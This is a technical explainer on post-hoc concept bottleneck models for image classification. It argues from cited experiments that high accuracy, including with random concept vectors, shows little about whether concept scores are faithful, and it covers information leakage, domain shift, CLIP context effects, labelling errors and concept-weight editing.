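A bank of random vectors, which stand for no concepts, can classify images about as well as a bank of vectors for named concepts. Midavaine and colleagues tested random vectors in their 2024 replication. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that the resulting PCBMs reached high accuracy, and they ran a similar test in 2026 to find out whether accuracy is evidence that a bottleneck's concepts are meaningful.

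### The random-vector experiments

Schmalwasser and colleagues made each random concept vector by drawing its d coordinates independently from a normal distribution and scaling the result to length 1. They froze these vectors along with the backbone, so only the head learned from the images. The head was a single linear layer with an elastic net penalty, as in a PCBM.

Schmalwasser and colleagues used four collections of images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the birds, and Elements, the generated shapes from Nicolson and colleagues' study of CAVs. The backbone was CLIP's ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 for the birds, and a small network of five convolutional layers for Elements. For comparison, they trained bottlenecks with named concepts. Some learned their concept vectors from Broden, and others from labels that a vision-language model assigned to the task's own images.

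On all four collections, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. The named banks were only slightly more accurate than random banks of the same size.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to rebuild each embedding from its scores on random vectors. The error fell steadily as they added vectors, so a large random bank preserves most of the information in the embedding, and the head can use that information much as a linear probe would.

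*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) proposes a sanity check for a related family of methods, which find concepts without labels. Any good measure of faithfulness should give random concepts a worse score than real ones, and several earlier measures fail this check. Accuracy nearly fails it too for post-hoc bottlenecks with large concept banks, because random concepts give almost the same accuracy as real ones.

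### The head and the bank form one linear map

A PCBM's head and concept bank together form one linear classifier on the embedding. If every concept vector has length 1, its class totals are

W C f(x) + b,

where W contains the head's weights.

This formula doesn't use the concepts' names, so swapping the labels "snow" and "stripes" in a finished bank would change neither the predictions nor the accuracy. Accuracy depends on which vectors are in the bank, but it can't show that any of them has the right name.

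The formula also shows when a bottleneck can match a linear probe. Suppose the probe gives class k the total v_k · f(x). If v_k is a weighted sum of the concept vectors, the head can reproduce the total exactly by using the same weights. Any d linearly independent vectors span the whole embedding space, so a bank that contains them can reproduce every linear probe. Any d random vectors are linearly independent with probability 1. If the bank has exactly d vectors and the probe's weights form the matrix V, the head needs the weights W = V C⁻¹.

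*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a general weakness of bottlenecks that end in a trained linear classifier. The classifier can undo whatever the concept bank did to the embedding, even if the bank is random.

### Why fewer than d vectors can be enough

Most concept banks have fewer vectors than the embedding has dimensions, d. On average, the span of m random vectors captures a fraction m/d of the squared length of any vector. For 170 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, that is 17%. If the image embeddings were spread evenly over all 1,000 dimensions, a head on such a bank would lose most of what the linear probe uses.

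But embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others. In the extreme case, they all lie in a q-dimensional subspace, where q is much smaller than d. Then q random vectors are enough to recover them exactly.

A small example has d = 3 and q = 2. Suppose every embedding has the form (a, b, a + b), so all the images lie on a plane. Take two arbitrary vectors, c_1 = (1, 0, 1) and c_2 = (0, 2, −1), and use plain dot products as scores:

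score_1 = 2a + b
score_2 = b − a

Solving these equations gives a = (score_1 − score_2)/3 and b = (score_1 + 2 score_2)/3. For the embedding (1, 2, 3), the scores are 4 and 1, which give back a = 1 and b = 2.

Suppose a linear probe uses only the third coordinate, so that v = (0, 0, 1). This vector is not a weighted sum of c_1 and c_2. Yet a head with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 computes (2 × 4 + 1)/3 = 3, the correct third coordinate, and the same weights give the correct third coordinate for every other embedding on the plane. If the two vectors were named "snow" and "stripes", a user would conclude that both concepts count in favour of the class.

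Schmalwasser and colleagues give the general version. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis of the subspace, so that f(x) = Uz for some list z of q numbers. The scores are then CUz. The matrix CU has m rows and q columns, and if the concept vectors are Gaussian and m is at least q, its columns are linearly independent with probability 1. In that case, its pseudoinverse

(CU)⁺ = ((CU)ᵀ CU)⁻¹ (CU)ᵀ

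recovers z from the scores. Multiplying z by U gives the embedding, and multiplying that by V gives the probe's class totals. All these steps are linear, so a head with the weights

W = V U (CU)⁺

performs them at once. The construction also works if the bottleneck passes each score through an invertible function such as tanh, provided the head undoes that function first.

In practice the match is only approximate, because real embeddings lie near a subspace at best, and the penalty on the weights may rule out the ones an exact match requires. The proof shows that a suitable head exists, and in the experiments training finds heads that work nearly as well.

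A named bank, like a random one, allows exact recovery if CU has linearly independent columns. But a bank full of near-synonyms covers fewer directions than its size suggests, whereas random vectors rarely point the same way. This may be partly why named banks have such a small advantage at equal size.

### Embeddings on a curved surface

Embeddings may lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result from 1984, shows that random projections approximately preserve the distances between a finite set of points. A later version covers all the points on a smooth surface, and Schmalwasser and colleagues apply it to embeddings. A random projection keeps every distance between two points on the surface to within a fraction ε, with probability 1 − p, if the number of vectors m is of the order of

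q log(dVR / τε) log(1/p) / ε².

Here q is the dimension of the surface, V is its volume, 1/τ limits how sharply it bends, and R describes how efficiently a set of sample points can cover it. The required number of vectors grows in proportion to q but only with the logarithm of d, so a longer embedding doesn't require many more.

The theorem assumes that the surface is smooth and of limited extent. Several studies have found that embeddings vary in far fewer than d dimensions, but Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold everywhere. Where it doesn't, they rely on an earlier proof that the expected error of a random bank goes to zero as m approaches d.

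The theorem also guarantees less for a PCBM than for other bottlenecks. If distances are preserved, the scores still contain the information, but unfolding a curved surface generally takes a nonlinear head, and a PCBM's head is usually linear. The required number of vectors can also be large. For a surface of 20 dimensions and ε = 0.1, q/ε² is 2,000, before the logarithms and an unspecified constant. Classes that are far apart can tolerate a larger ε, but the formula doesn't predict how well a bank of 170 vectors will do, so the experiments are better evidence of that.

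### Information leakage

Researchers call this kind of problem information leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) defines it as information in the scores that comes from the image but isn't accounted for by the concepts. A random bank is the extreme case because it has no concepts, so everything the head uses is leakage.

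A named score can leak other information even when it predicts its concept perfectly. Suppose the veil score is 2 for a lesion with a veil and a ruler beside it, 1 for a lesion with a veil and no ruler, and −1 for a lesion without a veil. A cut-off at zero detects every veil correctly, but when there is a veil, the score also reveals whether there is a ruler. Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary concept bottlenecks do nothing to prevent this, because their training only makes each score contain enough information to predict its concept. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image.

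To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They trained one classifier to predict each missing property from the true concept labels alone, and another to predict it from the labels and the scores. The leakage is how much adding the scores reduces uncertainty about the property. They also built a "minimal" bottleneck, which penalises any part of a score that the concept label can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls every score towards one of two fixed values.

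The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the minimal one at its strongest penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D show single objects in controlled scenes, and AwA2 contains animal photographs. Leakage is the percentage of uncertainty removed, averaged over the missing properties relevant to the task.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
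| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The clearest result is on Shapes3D, where the task was to name an object's shape and the concepts were properties such as colour and size, which hardly help. With four possible shapes, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The ordinary bottleneck predicted every shape and every concept correctly. Its perfect accuracy therefore did not show that it predicted the shapes from the concepts. Once the penalty had removed the leakage, shape accuracy fell to 30%, which is about what those concepts can support.

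Accuracy fell by only two to four points on the photographs, and some of that drop may come from slightly worse concept predictions, at least for the birds and AwA2. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced the leakage, so the small drop in accuracy there doesn't show how much the model depended on the leakage.

Almudévar and colleagues trained the network and the classifier together, so training could add useful information to the concept scores. A PCBM's concept vectors are fixed before the head is trained, so training the head can't change the scores. But the projection of an embedding onto a concept vector still varies among images that all show the concept, and with enough concepts this variation can carry most of the information in the embedding.

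Schmalwasser and colleagues found leakage in PCBMs too. On Elements, they learned concept vectors from the task's own images. These vectors predicted the concepts without error, but the trained head still used leaked information, scoring 0.56 on a measure where zero means no leakage. The score was 0.41 when they learned the vectors from visually different images. So leakage and wrong concept vectors are separate problems, and a test for one can miss the other.

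Leakage also undermines corrections by users. When Almudévar and colleagues replaced many of an ordinary bottleneck's scores with values for the true concepts, its error sometimes rose, probably because the corrections erased other information the classifier had learned to use.

### Do yes-or-no scores prevent it?

One remedy is to reduce each score to yes or no before the head uses it. Bottlenecks that did this were only 24% accurate on MPI3D and 30% accurate on Shapes3D, similar to the minimal bottleneck. In those experiments the yes-or-no answers were always correct, so they contained no information beyond the concepts.

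Even if its answers aren't reliable, a large concept bank can leak information about the embeddings, because hundreds of meaningless yes-or-no scores can preserve much of the geometry that a classifier needs. Suppose each answer is the sign of an embedding's score on a random vector. The probability that two embeddings get different answers is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. With 500 random vectors, two embeddings 36 degrees apart will disagree on about 100 answers, give or take 9, which is enough to estimate the angle to within about three degrees.

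### Small banks and sparse heads

The recovery argument applies best to large concept banks and to heads that use all of their scores. A PCBM with eight concepts, or with five non-zero weights per class, arguably leaves little room for recovering the embedding.

For small banks, the objection depends more on q than on d. Eight vectors are few compared with an embedding of 2,048 numbers, but the backbone's training makes it likely that the HAM10000 embeddings vary mostly along one benign-to-malignant direction. If so, q is close to 1, and a single random vector would rank most lesions correctly unless it was almost at right angles to that direction. The high AUROC with eight named concepts is therefore weak evidence for the concepts until someone tries eight random vectors on the same embeddings.

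Sparsity is a better safeguard. A head generally needs a weight on every score to recover the embedding, and a penalty or a strict limit on the number of weights prevents that. In 1,000 dimensions, the closest of 500 random vectors to a given class direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.1 with it, so five of them can't approximate that direction well. A relevant named concept may be much closer. Named concepts have less of an advantage if the embeddings vary in only a few dozen dimensions, because random vectors then line up with the class direction more often.

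Schmalwasser and colleagues compared concept banks of equal size, but equal size doesn't guarantee equally sparse heads. Shi and colleagues used a stricter measure, the accuracy a model reaches when it relies on about five concepts per prediction. Under this limit, their model averaged 71.1% on four benchmarks, 2.5 points more than the best earlier bottleneck in their comparison.

That model also drops the trained linear head. One layer converts images into concept scores, and another converts class names into scores for the same concepts. The model then predicts the class whose scores best match the image's. Because the class weights come from the class name, no separate head can learn to undo the bank's projection, which removes one route for leakage. But both layers learn partly from a classification loss, so training can still push class information into the scores, which is the route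 that Almudévar and colleagues describe.

High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly, even when the head is sparse. If five scores per class give high accuracy, the concept vectors that produce those scores must be useful for the task, but swapping their names would leave the accuracy unchanged.

### What the random vectors leave open

Good accuracy from random vectors doesn't prove that named vectors are wrong, because a large enough bank of accurate concept vectors would also classify well. But high accuracy is weak evidence that the names are right, since it is likely whether they are right or wrong. For example, suppose there is an even chance that a bank's names are right, and that the bank would reach high accuracy with probability 0.95 if they were right and 0.90 if they were wrong. Observing high accuracy then raises the chance that the names are right only from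 50% to 51%.

Low accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are wrong either. In the Shapes3D experiment, the bottleneck with the least leakage had correct concepts but only 30% accuracy, because those concepts had little to do with the task.

The choice of vectors sometimes affects accuracy, as when text concepts improved it on CIFAR-10. That gain is evidence that the text vectors were more useful for the task, but not that their names are right.

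### More informative comparisons

A bank of random vectors would be a useful baseline for any published accuracy figure. It should match the named bank in the number of vectors and in the number of non-zero weights per class in its head. Repeating the test with many random banks would show how much accuracy varies by chance. If the named bank had a large advantage when the head was limited to five non-zero weights per class, that would be good evidence that its vectors capture something relevant to the classes. If the advantage disappeared when the head could use every score, that would suggest the unrestricted head was mostly recovering the embedding.

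Testing the concept names as well requires setting the head's weights without using any images. For the birds, the weights could come from an ornithologist's table of each species' attributes. Swapping "red belly" and "black wings" would then change the predictions, and random vectors would do little better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues used a fixed head of this kind on Elements, where a simple, exact rule links concepts to classes.

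High accuracy with a fixed head would be much stronger evidence that the names are right. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a fixed head also needs a cut-off above which a concept counts as "present". PCBM scores don't come with one, so a good concept vector could fail the test just because its scores are on the wrong scale. Setting the cut-offs from a few dozen labelled images of the task would remove most of this problem, and the same images could be used to check each concept score directly.

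## Do the scores track the concepts in the task's own images?

Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness without reference to the head. Let π be the map that turns an embedding into concept scores, and let y(x) list the true concept labels of image x, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The map is faithful if it minimises

average of L(π(f(x)), y(x))

over the images of the task, where L is a loss that grows as the scores move away from the true labels.

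A faithful map therefore has the lowest concept error that any map of its kind can reach with the given backbone, though that error may still be high. This definition covers only the task's images, so a vector that detects stripes perfectly in Broden photographs is still unfaithful if it misses them in the images the model must classify.

Users of a PCBM can rarely minimise this loss directly, because the task's images have no concept labels. They instead rely on labelled images from elsewhere or on a model such as CLIP, and either can produce scores that don't track the concepts they are named after.

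### Concept images that look unlike the task's

Schmalwasser and colleagues used the Elements dataset to measure concept error. In Elements, Nicolson and colleagues define every object by seven properties: colour, brightness, size, shape, position, texture and texture shift. A program draws the images from these properties, so the correct concept labels and the rule linking concepts to classes are both known exactly.

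Schmalwasser and colleagues first trained a small network on images that contained several objects. They then froze it and gave the PCBM a different task, which was to name the object in an image that contained only one, such as a "red striped square". There were 36 possible classes. They learned the concept vectors from four sources of images:

- single objects, as in the task itself
- groups of objects that all share the concept
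- groups in which at least one object has the concept
- abstract patterns that show the concept but look very different from the task's images

The table gives accuracy in percent. The learned head is the usual trained classifier, and the fixed head applies the true rule that maps concepts to classes.

| Source of concept images | Concepts, source images | Concepts, task images | Learned head | Fixed head |
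|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All objects share the concept | 100 | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| At least one object has it | 82 | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Abstract patterns | 98 | 77 | 100 | 21 |

With the abstract patterns, a user could easily miss the problem. The vectors would reach 98% on further patterns, and the finished classifier would reach 100% on the task. Only the fixed head's 21% shows that the scores don't track the concepts they are named after.

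The 77% concept accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. If the classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, 36 classes require at least ten concepts, and each image shows exactly three, so always answering "absent" would be right at least 70% of the time. To name an object, the fixed head has to get all three properties right. If it got each one right 60% of the time, independently, it would name about 22% of the objects correctly (0.6³).

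The groups that share a concept have the opposite pattern, with only 70% concept accuracy but 99% accuracy for the fixed head. Their vectors were nearly parallel to reference vectors learned from the task's own images, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the cut-offs were probably wrong. An image full of striped objects may score higher than an image with one, so a cut-off learned from groups would be too high for single objects. A fixed head that compares scores with one another could still pick the right class. The 99% is the more relevant figure for a PCBM because it discards the cut-off.

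Earlier work had shown that concept vectors depend heavily on the images used to learn them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) learned vectors for 32 concepts from each of two collections, ADE20k and Pascal, both part of Broden. The backbone was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The vectors detected their concepts well within their own collection, with an average AUROC above 0.85. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, so they were almost at right angles. For "rock", the similarity was slightly negative.

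Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in what they show. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend concept images that resemble the network's training data. For a PCBM, the results on Elements suggest using concept images that resemble the task's images instead. The distinction matters when the backbone was trained on a different kind of image.

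A vector from one collection can work on the other even when its cosine similarity to the reference vector is low. In another experiment, Schmalwasser and colleagues obtained vectors with a similarity of just 0.02 to the reference vectors that still classified 98% of the concepts in the task's images correctly. Testing the vectors on labelled images is therefore more informative than comparing their directions.

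### Predicting the error without concept labels

When the task has no concept labels, a user can't measure the error directly. Schmalwasser and colleagues instead apply a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who studied classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another. For a classifier h that decides whether a concept is present, the bound is

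task error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + Ω + λ

Here the source is the set of concept images. The other three terms need some explanation:

- d is the divergence between the two sets. Any two classifiers disagree on some fraction of the source images and some fraction of the task images. Over all pairs of classifiers of the same type, d is twice the largest difference between these fractions.
- Ω allows for the error in estimating d from a limited number of images.
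- λ is the lowest total error, source error plus task error, that any single classifier of this type can reach.

Let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. On the task's images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d/2 higher on the task's images than on the source images, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these errors and d/2 gives the bound, apart from Ω. With a source error of 0.02, a divergence of 0.4 and a λ of 0.03, the task error would be at most 0.25 plus Ω.

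For realistic numbers of images, Ω makes the bound useless as a guarantee. Its formula is

Ω = 4 √((2D log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of images from each set and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. D is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifiers are and equals 2,049 for linear classifiers on an embedding of 2,048 numbers. With 10,000 images from each set, Ω is about 8, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting Ω below 0.1 would take more than 100 million images from each set. Schmalwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by using the bound only to compare sets of equal size, for which Ω is the same.

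They also treat λ as negligible because they assume covariate shift. Under this assumption, the two sets contain different kinds of images, but any given image would get the same concept labels in both.

Covariate shift alone doesn't make λ small, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In their example, source points and task points alternate along a line, with the concept absent from every source point and present in every task point. No point has two conflicting labels, so covariate shift holds, and the sets are so finely mixed that d is tiny. But if a classifier can only place one cut-off on the line, getting all the source points right means getting nearly all the task points wrong, and λ is close to 1.

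Real embeddings are unlikely to be this awkward. For concept vectors, λ is small if one flat boundary can separate striped from unstriped images in both sets. Checking for such a boundary still requires concept labels for some of the task's images.

The practical test estimates only d. A user trains a linear classifier to tell concept images from task images by their embeddings, measures its error ε on new images, and computes

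d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 1.6 if it is wrong on 10% of images. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this method gives a lower bound on the divergence, while the theorem requires an upper bound, so a low estimate can't guarantee that the vectors will transfer.

Schmalwasser and colleagues ran the test on every pairing of the four Elements sources. The estimates correlated with the change in concept error between the source and target images, with a correlation above 0.9. They repeated the test with Broden and the bird photographs, after matching concepts such as "beak" and "bill", and found a correlation above 0.85.

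These correlations may be higher than a PCBM user should expect. Broden and the birds give only four pairings, and some of these compare a set with itself, where both numbers are close to zero. The researchers also describe fitting each vector with positive images from one set and negative images from the other. A vector for "beak" could then separate its examples just by telling Broden photographs from bird photographs, which is the same difference that the test measures. The published PCBM vectors from Broden use positives and negatives from the same collection, so they don't have this weakness.

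The test can also wrongly flag concepts that transfer well. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so a classifier could probably tell them from Broden photographs by their blur alone, which would give every concept a high divergence. The test is therefore better for choosing between sets of concept images than for deciding whether a particular vector works.

### Text vectors that respond to context

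Text concept vectors avoid the problem of mismatched concept images, but their scores can reflect things that usually accompany a concept. An image of a cat may get a high "tail" score even when the tail is out of view.

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, published in October 2025, tested this with photographs from ImageNet, the bird collection and MonumAI, a collection of monuments in four architectural styles. Each of the 29 scenarios combined a concept, a class that usually has it and a class that never does. One scenario used "tail", tiger cats and gondolas. The researchers drew random samples of tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas, and computed the average CLIP score for "tail" in each group.

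A comparison counts as a failure when the group of images without the concept has a higher average score than the group with it. Random scores would fail half the time. The table gives the failure rates and the average scores, which are not on a standard scale.

| Images | Concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
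| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

Within a class, the concept's presence made almost no difference to the score. On ImageNet, it raised the average score by 0.17, while changing to the other class lowered it by 4.36, about 26 times as much. In these experiments, a "tail" score mostly shows whether the image contains the kind of thing that has a tail.

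The failure rates compare group averages, so they don't mean CLIP misjudged 40 to 50% of individual images. For individual images of the same class, the researchers report an AUROC of 0.55 on MonumAI, 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.49 on the birds, little or no better than guessing.

Moayeri and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.8 for text vectors on everyday attributes, but they compared images across classes, where a score that tracks the class also predicts most of the attributes correctly. Their result is compatible with the one above if the scores contain a lot of information about the class and little about whether the concept is visible.

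This would hardly affect a PCBM's accuracy, since the head needs only the information that an image shows a cat to classify it correctly. But it would harm the explanation, because a user who sees a high "tail" score may not find a tail in the image.

The researchers also proposed a remedy, CHILI, which splits the CLIP score into contributions from different parts of the image and different attention heads, the components that combine information from across the image. It gives more weight to the heads whose activity overlaps with the concept's true location in a set of annotated images. This raised the AUROC to 0.59 on MonumAI, 0.60 on ImageNet and 0.53 on the birds. Bottlenecks built on the new scores lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The improvement is small, and CHILI requires images in which someone has outlined the concepts.

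Some of the original failures may come from the choice of images. The researchers note that images without the concept were more often close-ups, which tend to get higher scores. A close-up of a cat's face leaves out the tail but makes the cat more prominent. For the birds, the concept labels came from Grounding DINO, a model that detects objects described in words, and its mistakes would push the measured failure rate towards 50%. The experiments also used vision-transformer versions of CLIP, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the ResNet-50 version.

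Vectors learned from labelled images may respond to context too. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many Broden concepts were harder to learn than the scenes they are supposed to explain. For instance, toilets, showers and bathtubs were harder to detect than bathrooms. If the backbone encodes "bathroom" more clearly than "bathtub", a vector for bathtubs may partly rely on the look of the room.

### Learning from labels that CLIP assigns

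A PCBM built from words uses the text vectors directly as its concept vectors. Some other post-hoc bottlenecks use a model like CLIP to label the task's images, then fit concept vectors to those labels. Label-free CBM uses CLIP's similarity scores as labels, and VLG-CBM uses yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO. Schmalwasser and colleagues' analysis of label errors applies to these fitted models.

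Let y be the true label of a concept, ỹ the assigned label and ŷ the fitted prediction. If a linear layer fits the assigned labels as well as possible, then for every coordinate f_j of the embedding,

average of (ŷ − ỹ) f_j = 0

For the fit to be best for the true labels as well, the same has to hold with y in place of ỹ. Subtracting one condition from the other leaves

average of (ỹ − y) f_j = 0

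The assigned labels can therefore contain many errors without changing the best fit, provided the errors are unrelated to every coordinate of the embedding. Without a penalty on the weights, this holds for squared error and for cross-entropy with the usual sigmoid or softmax output.

Suppose one coordinate is 1 for images with water and 0 for all others, and the labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water. If 20 out of 100 images show water without a boat, the average for this coordinate is 0.2 instead of zero, and the fit will treat water as evidence for boats. If the model added a boat to ten water images and missed the boat in ten other water images, the errors would cancel for this coordinate.

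Random flips of yes-or-no labels don't strictly satisfy the condition, because they lower the labels of some images with boats and raise the labels of some without, but they do little damage. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random gives an average label of 0.75 for images with a boat and 0.25 for images without one. With enough images, the fitted predictions for the two groups should still fall on opposite sides of 0.5.

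Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements. They trained Label-free CBMs on true labels with 25% random errors, on labels from CLIP, and on labels from DINOv3, a newer image model. They also trained a VLG-CBM. The table gives accuracy in percent, with concept accuracy measured against the true labels.

| Source of labels | Concepts, task images | Learned head | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
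| True labels, 25% flipped | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

As expected, the random errors almost disappeared from the concept scores, but the errors of all three labelling models remained. The learned heads again reached 99 or 100% in every case.

The Grounding DINO result shows why concept accuracy can mislead. Its model labelled 85% of the concepts correctly, but the fixed head identified the object only 4% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Grounding DINO labelled a few concepts perfectly, including "triangle" and "blue", but often failed to detect others that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model can miss the ones that are present and still have high accuracy, even though the fixed head needs them to identify the object.

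Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest comparing labelling models by the correlation between their label errors and the backbone's activations. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which makes Grounding DINO the best choice by this measure. But its fixed head did far worse than those of the other two, so this correlation alone isn't enough to choose a labelling model. The measure also requires true concept labels to identify the errors, and a user who has those labels can train on them.

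The derivation doesn't cover a PCBM that uses text vectors directly, because such a model skips the fit to assigned labels, where errors could cancel. The failures may still be related, since CLIP also uses text vectors to assign labels.

### From synthetic shapes to real images

The Elements results show that a model can be perfectly accurate even when its concept scores are unfaithful, but they don't show how common this is in practice. The images are simple shapes on a white background, and the backbone is small. Schmalwasser and colleagues think Grounding DINO did badly partly because it was trained on natural photographs, so its labels may do less damage on everyday images. On the birds, they examined the first 50 attributes and again found that the errors of all three labelling models were related to the backbone's activations. But human labels for bird attributes are unreliable, so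 some of the apparent errors may be correct.

A fixed head also requires a known rule for deriving classes from concepts, which few real tasks have. Even true concept labels are rare. The bird labels describe species rather than individual photographs, so they can't show whether a "black wings" score responds to visible wings or just to the species.

Neither Schmalwasser and colleagues nor the CHILI researchers tested the skin-lesion concepts. The images used to learn those concepts and the lesions to be classified come from different collections, so a mismatch is possible. A dermatologist could check the score for blue-whitish veils by labelling which of a sample of the task's malignant lesions have one, then comparing the scores of lesions with and without a veil. Including benign lesions would weaken the test, because a score that only measured how malignant a lesion looks could then do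 well.

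## Can editing concept weights remove a spurious correlation?

If a PCBM has learned to treat dogs as evidence for tables, a user can set the weight between "dog" and "table" to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues presented such edits as a main benefit of their method because the edits require no retraining or new images. Their experiments showed clear gains, but a 2024 replication found none, and accuracy fell in a similar experiment in 2026.

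### Correcting one image or changing the model

The original concept bottleneck and the method of Laguna and colleagues let users correct a concept score for one image, which helps when the score is wrong. With a spurious correlation, the scores may all be right. If the model classifies a photograph of a dog on a beach as "table", the high "dog" score is correct, and the mistake is in the weight connecting "dog" to "table".

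Correcting many scores by hand is also slow. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduce the work by letting one correction update related concepts. They freeze a trained concept bottleneck and add a small module that learns how the concepts vary together. It treats the concepts' logits, the numbers that a sigmoid function turns into probabilities, as draws from a multivariate normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. If a user changes the logit of concept i from μ_i to η_i, the mean for any other concept j becomes

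μ_j + (Σ_ji / Σ_ii)(η_i − μ_i)

Suppose the variance for "red belly" is 2 and its covariance with "red breast" is 1. Raising the logit for "red belly" by 4 then raises the logit for "red breast" by 2.

Hoffmann and colleagues simulated corrections on the bird photographs, starting with the concept the model was least sure of. Species accuracy, averaged over the whole range of corrections, was 0.968 with the module and 0.955 without it. The module took about 12 minutes to train, while the bottleneck took two hours. They tested only this dataset, where all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so one concept probably reveals more about the others than it would in most tasks. The method also starts from a bottleneck trained with concept labels, which a PCBM is meant to avoid, and each correction still affects only one image.

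### Pruning and renormalisation

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested two edits meant to change the model for every image. One of them, pruning, sets a concept's weight for one class to zero. Pruning "dog" for the class "table" leaves the weights between "dog" and all other classes unchanged.

Pruning a large weight can leave a class at a disadvantage, because the other classes keep all of theirs. Renormalisation is meant to correct this by enlarging the class's remaining weights. If P is the set of pruned concepts and R the set of remaining ones, each weight in R becomes

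new w_i = w_i × (1 + sum of |w| over P / sum of |w| over R)

Yuksekgonul and colleagues considered only positive weights in these experiments. Suppose the class "table" has weights of 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "legs" and 0.1 for "wood". Pruning "dog" leaves a sum of 0.4, so the remaining weights are multiplied by 1 + 0.6/0.4 = 2.5. The new weights are 0.75 for "legs" and 0.25 for "wood", which again add up to 1.

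Renormalisation restores the sum of the weights, but not necessarily the class's usual total score, which also depends on the concept scores. If "legs" and "wood" tend to have lower scores than "dog", "table" is still at a disadvantage. The scaling factor can also be very large. If "dog" had 95% of the weight, removing it and renormalising would multiply the remaining weights by 20, including any small ones that the head had learned from noise.

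### The original MetaShift experiment

MetaShift groups photographs by the objects that appear together in them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used it to build ten scenarios, each with five classes. In each scenario, one class always appeared with the same object in the training images, such as a dog, but with a different object in the test images, such as a cat. The researchers then pruned the concept for the training object from that class. For comparison, they fine-tuned the PCBM on images from the test domain.

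Average accuracy was 0.656 before editing, 0.686 after pruning, 0.750 after pruning and renormalisation, and 0.859 after fine-tuning. Pruning with renormalisation used no images and achieved 46% of the gain from fine-tuning. The table gives the results for each scenario.

| Training images | Test images | Unedited | Pruned | Renormalised | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds with dogs | Beds with cats | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.920 |
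| Beds with cats | Beds with dogs | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.940 |
| Tables with dogs | Tables with cats | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.620 | 0.760 |
| Tables with cats | Tables with dogs | 0.660 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Tables with books | Tables with dogs | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.780 | 0.720 |
| Tables with books | Tables with cats | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.820 |
| Cars with dogs | Cars with cats | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.744 | 0.949 |
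| Cars with cats | Cars with dogs | 0.620 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Cows with dogs | Cows with cats | 0.778 | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.944 |
| Keyboards with dogs | Keyboards with cats | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.720 | 0.940 |

Pruning alone improved accuracy in five scenarios and lowered it in three. Most of the average gain came from the cars photographed with cats, and without that scenario the average gain would be less than one percentage point. The accuracies in the pruned column average 0.677, not the published 0.686. Renormalised pruning is more convincing, since it never lowered accuracy and its gains ranged from zero to 22 points.

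These accuracies seem to cover only the class whose companion changed. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/50, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues had 50 test images per class. (The accuracies for cars with cats and for cows fit 39 and 36 images.) Renormalisation enlarges the class's remaining positive weights, which can make the model answer "table" more often for every kind of image. Accuracy on tables alone would not reveal this, since a model that always answered "table" would score perfectly. The experiment would be stronger with a count of the beaches and stoves that the edited model mistook for tables.

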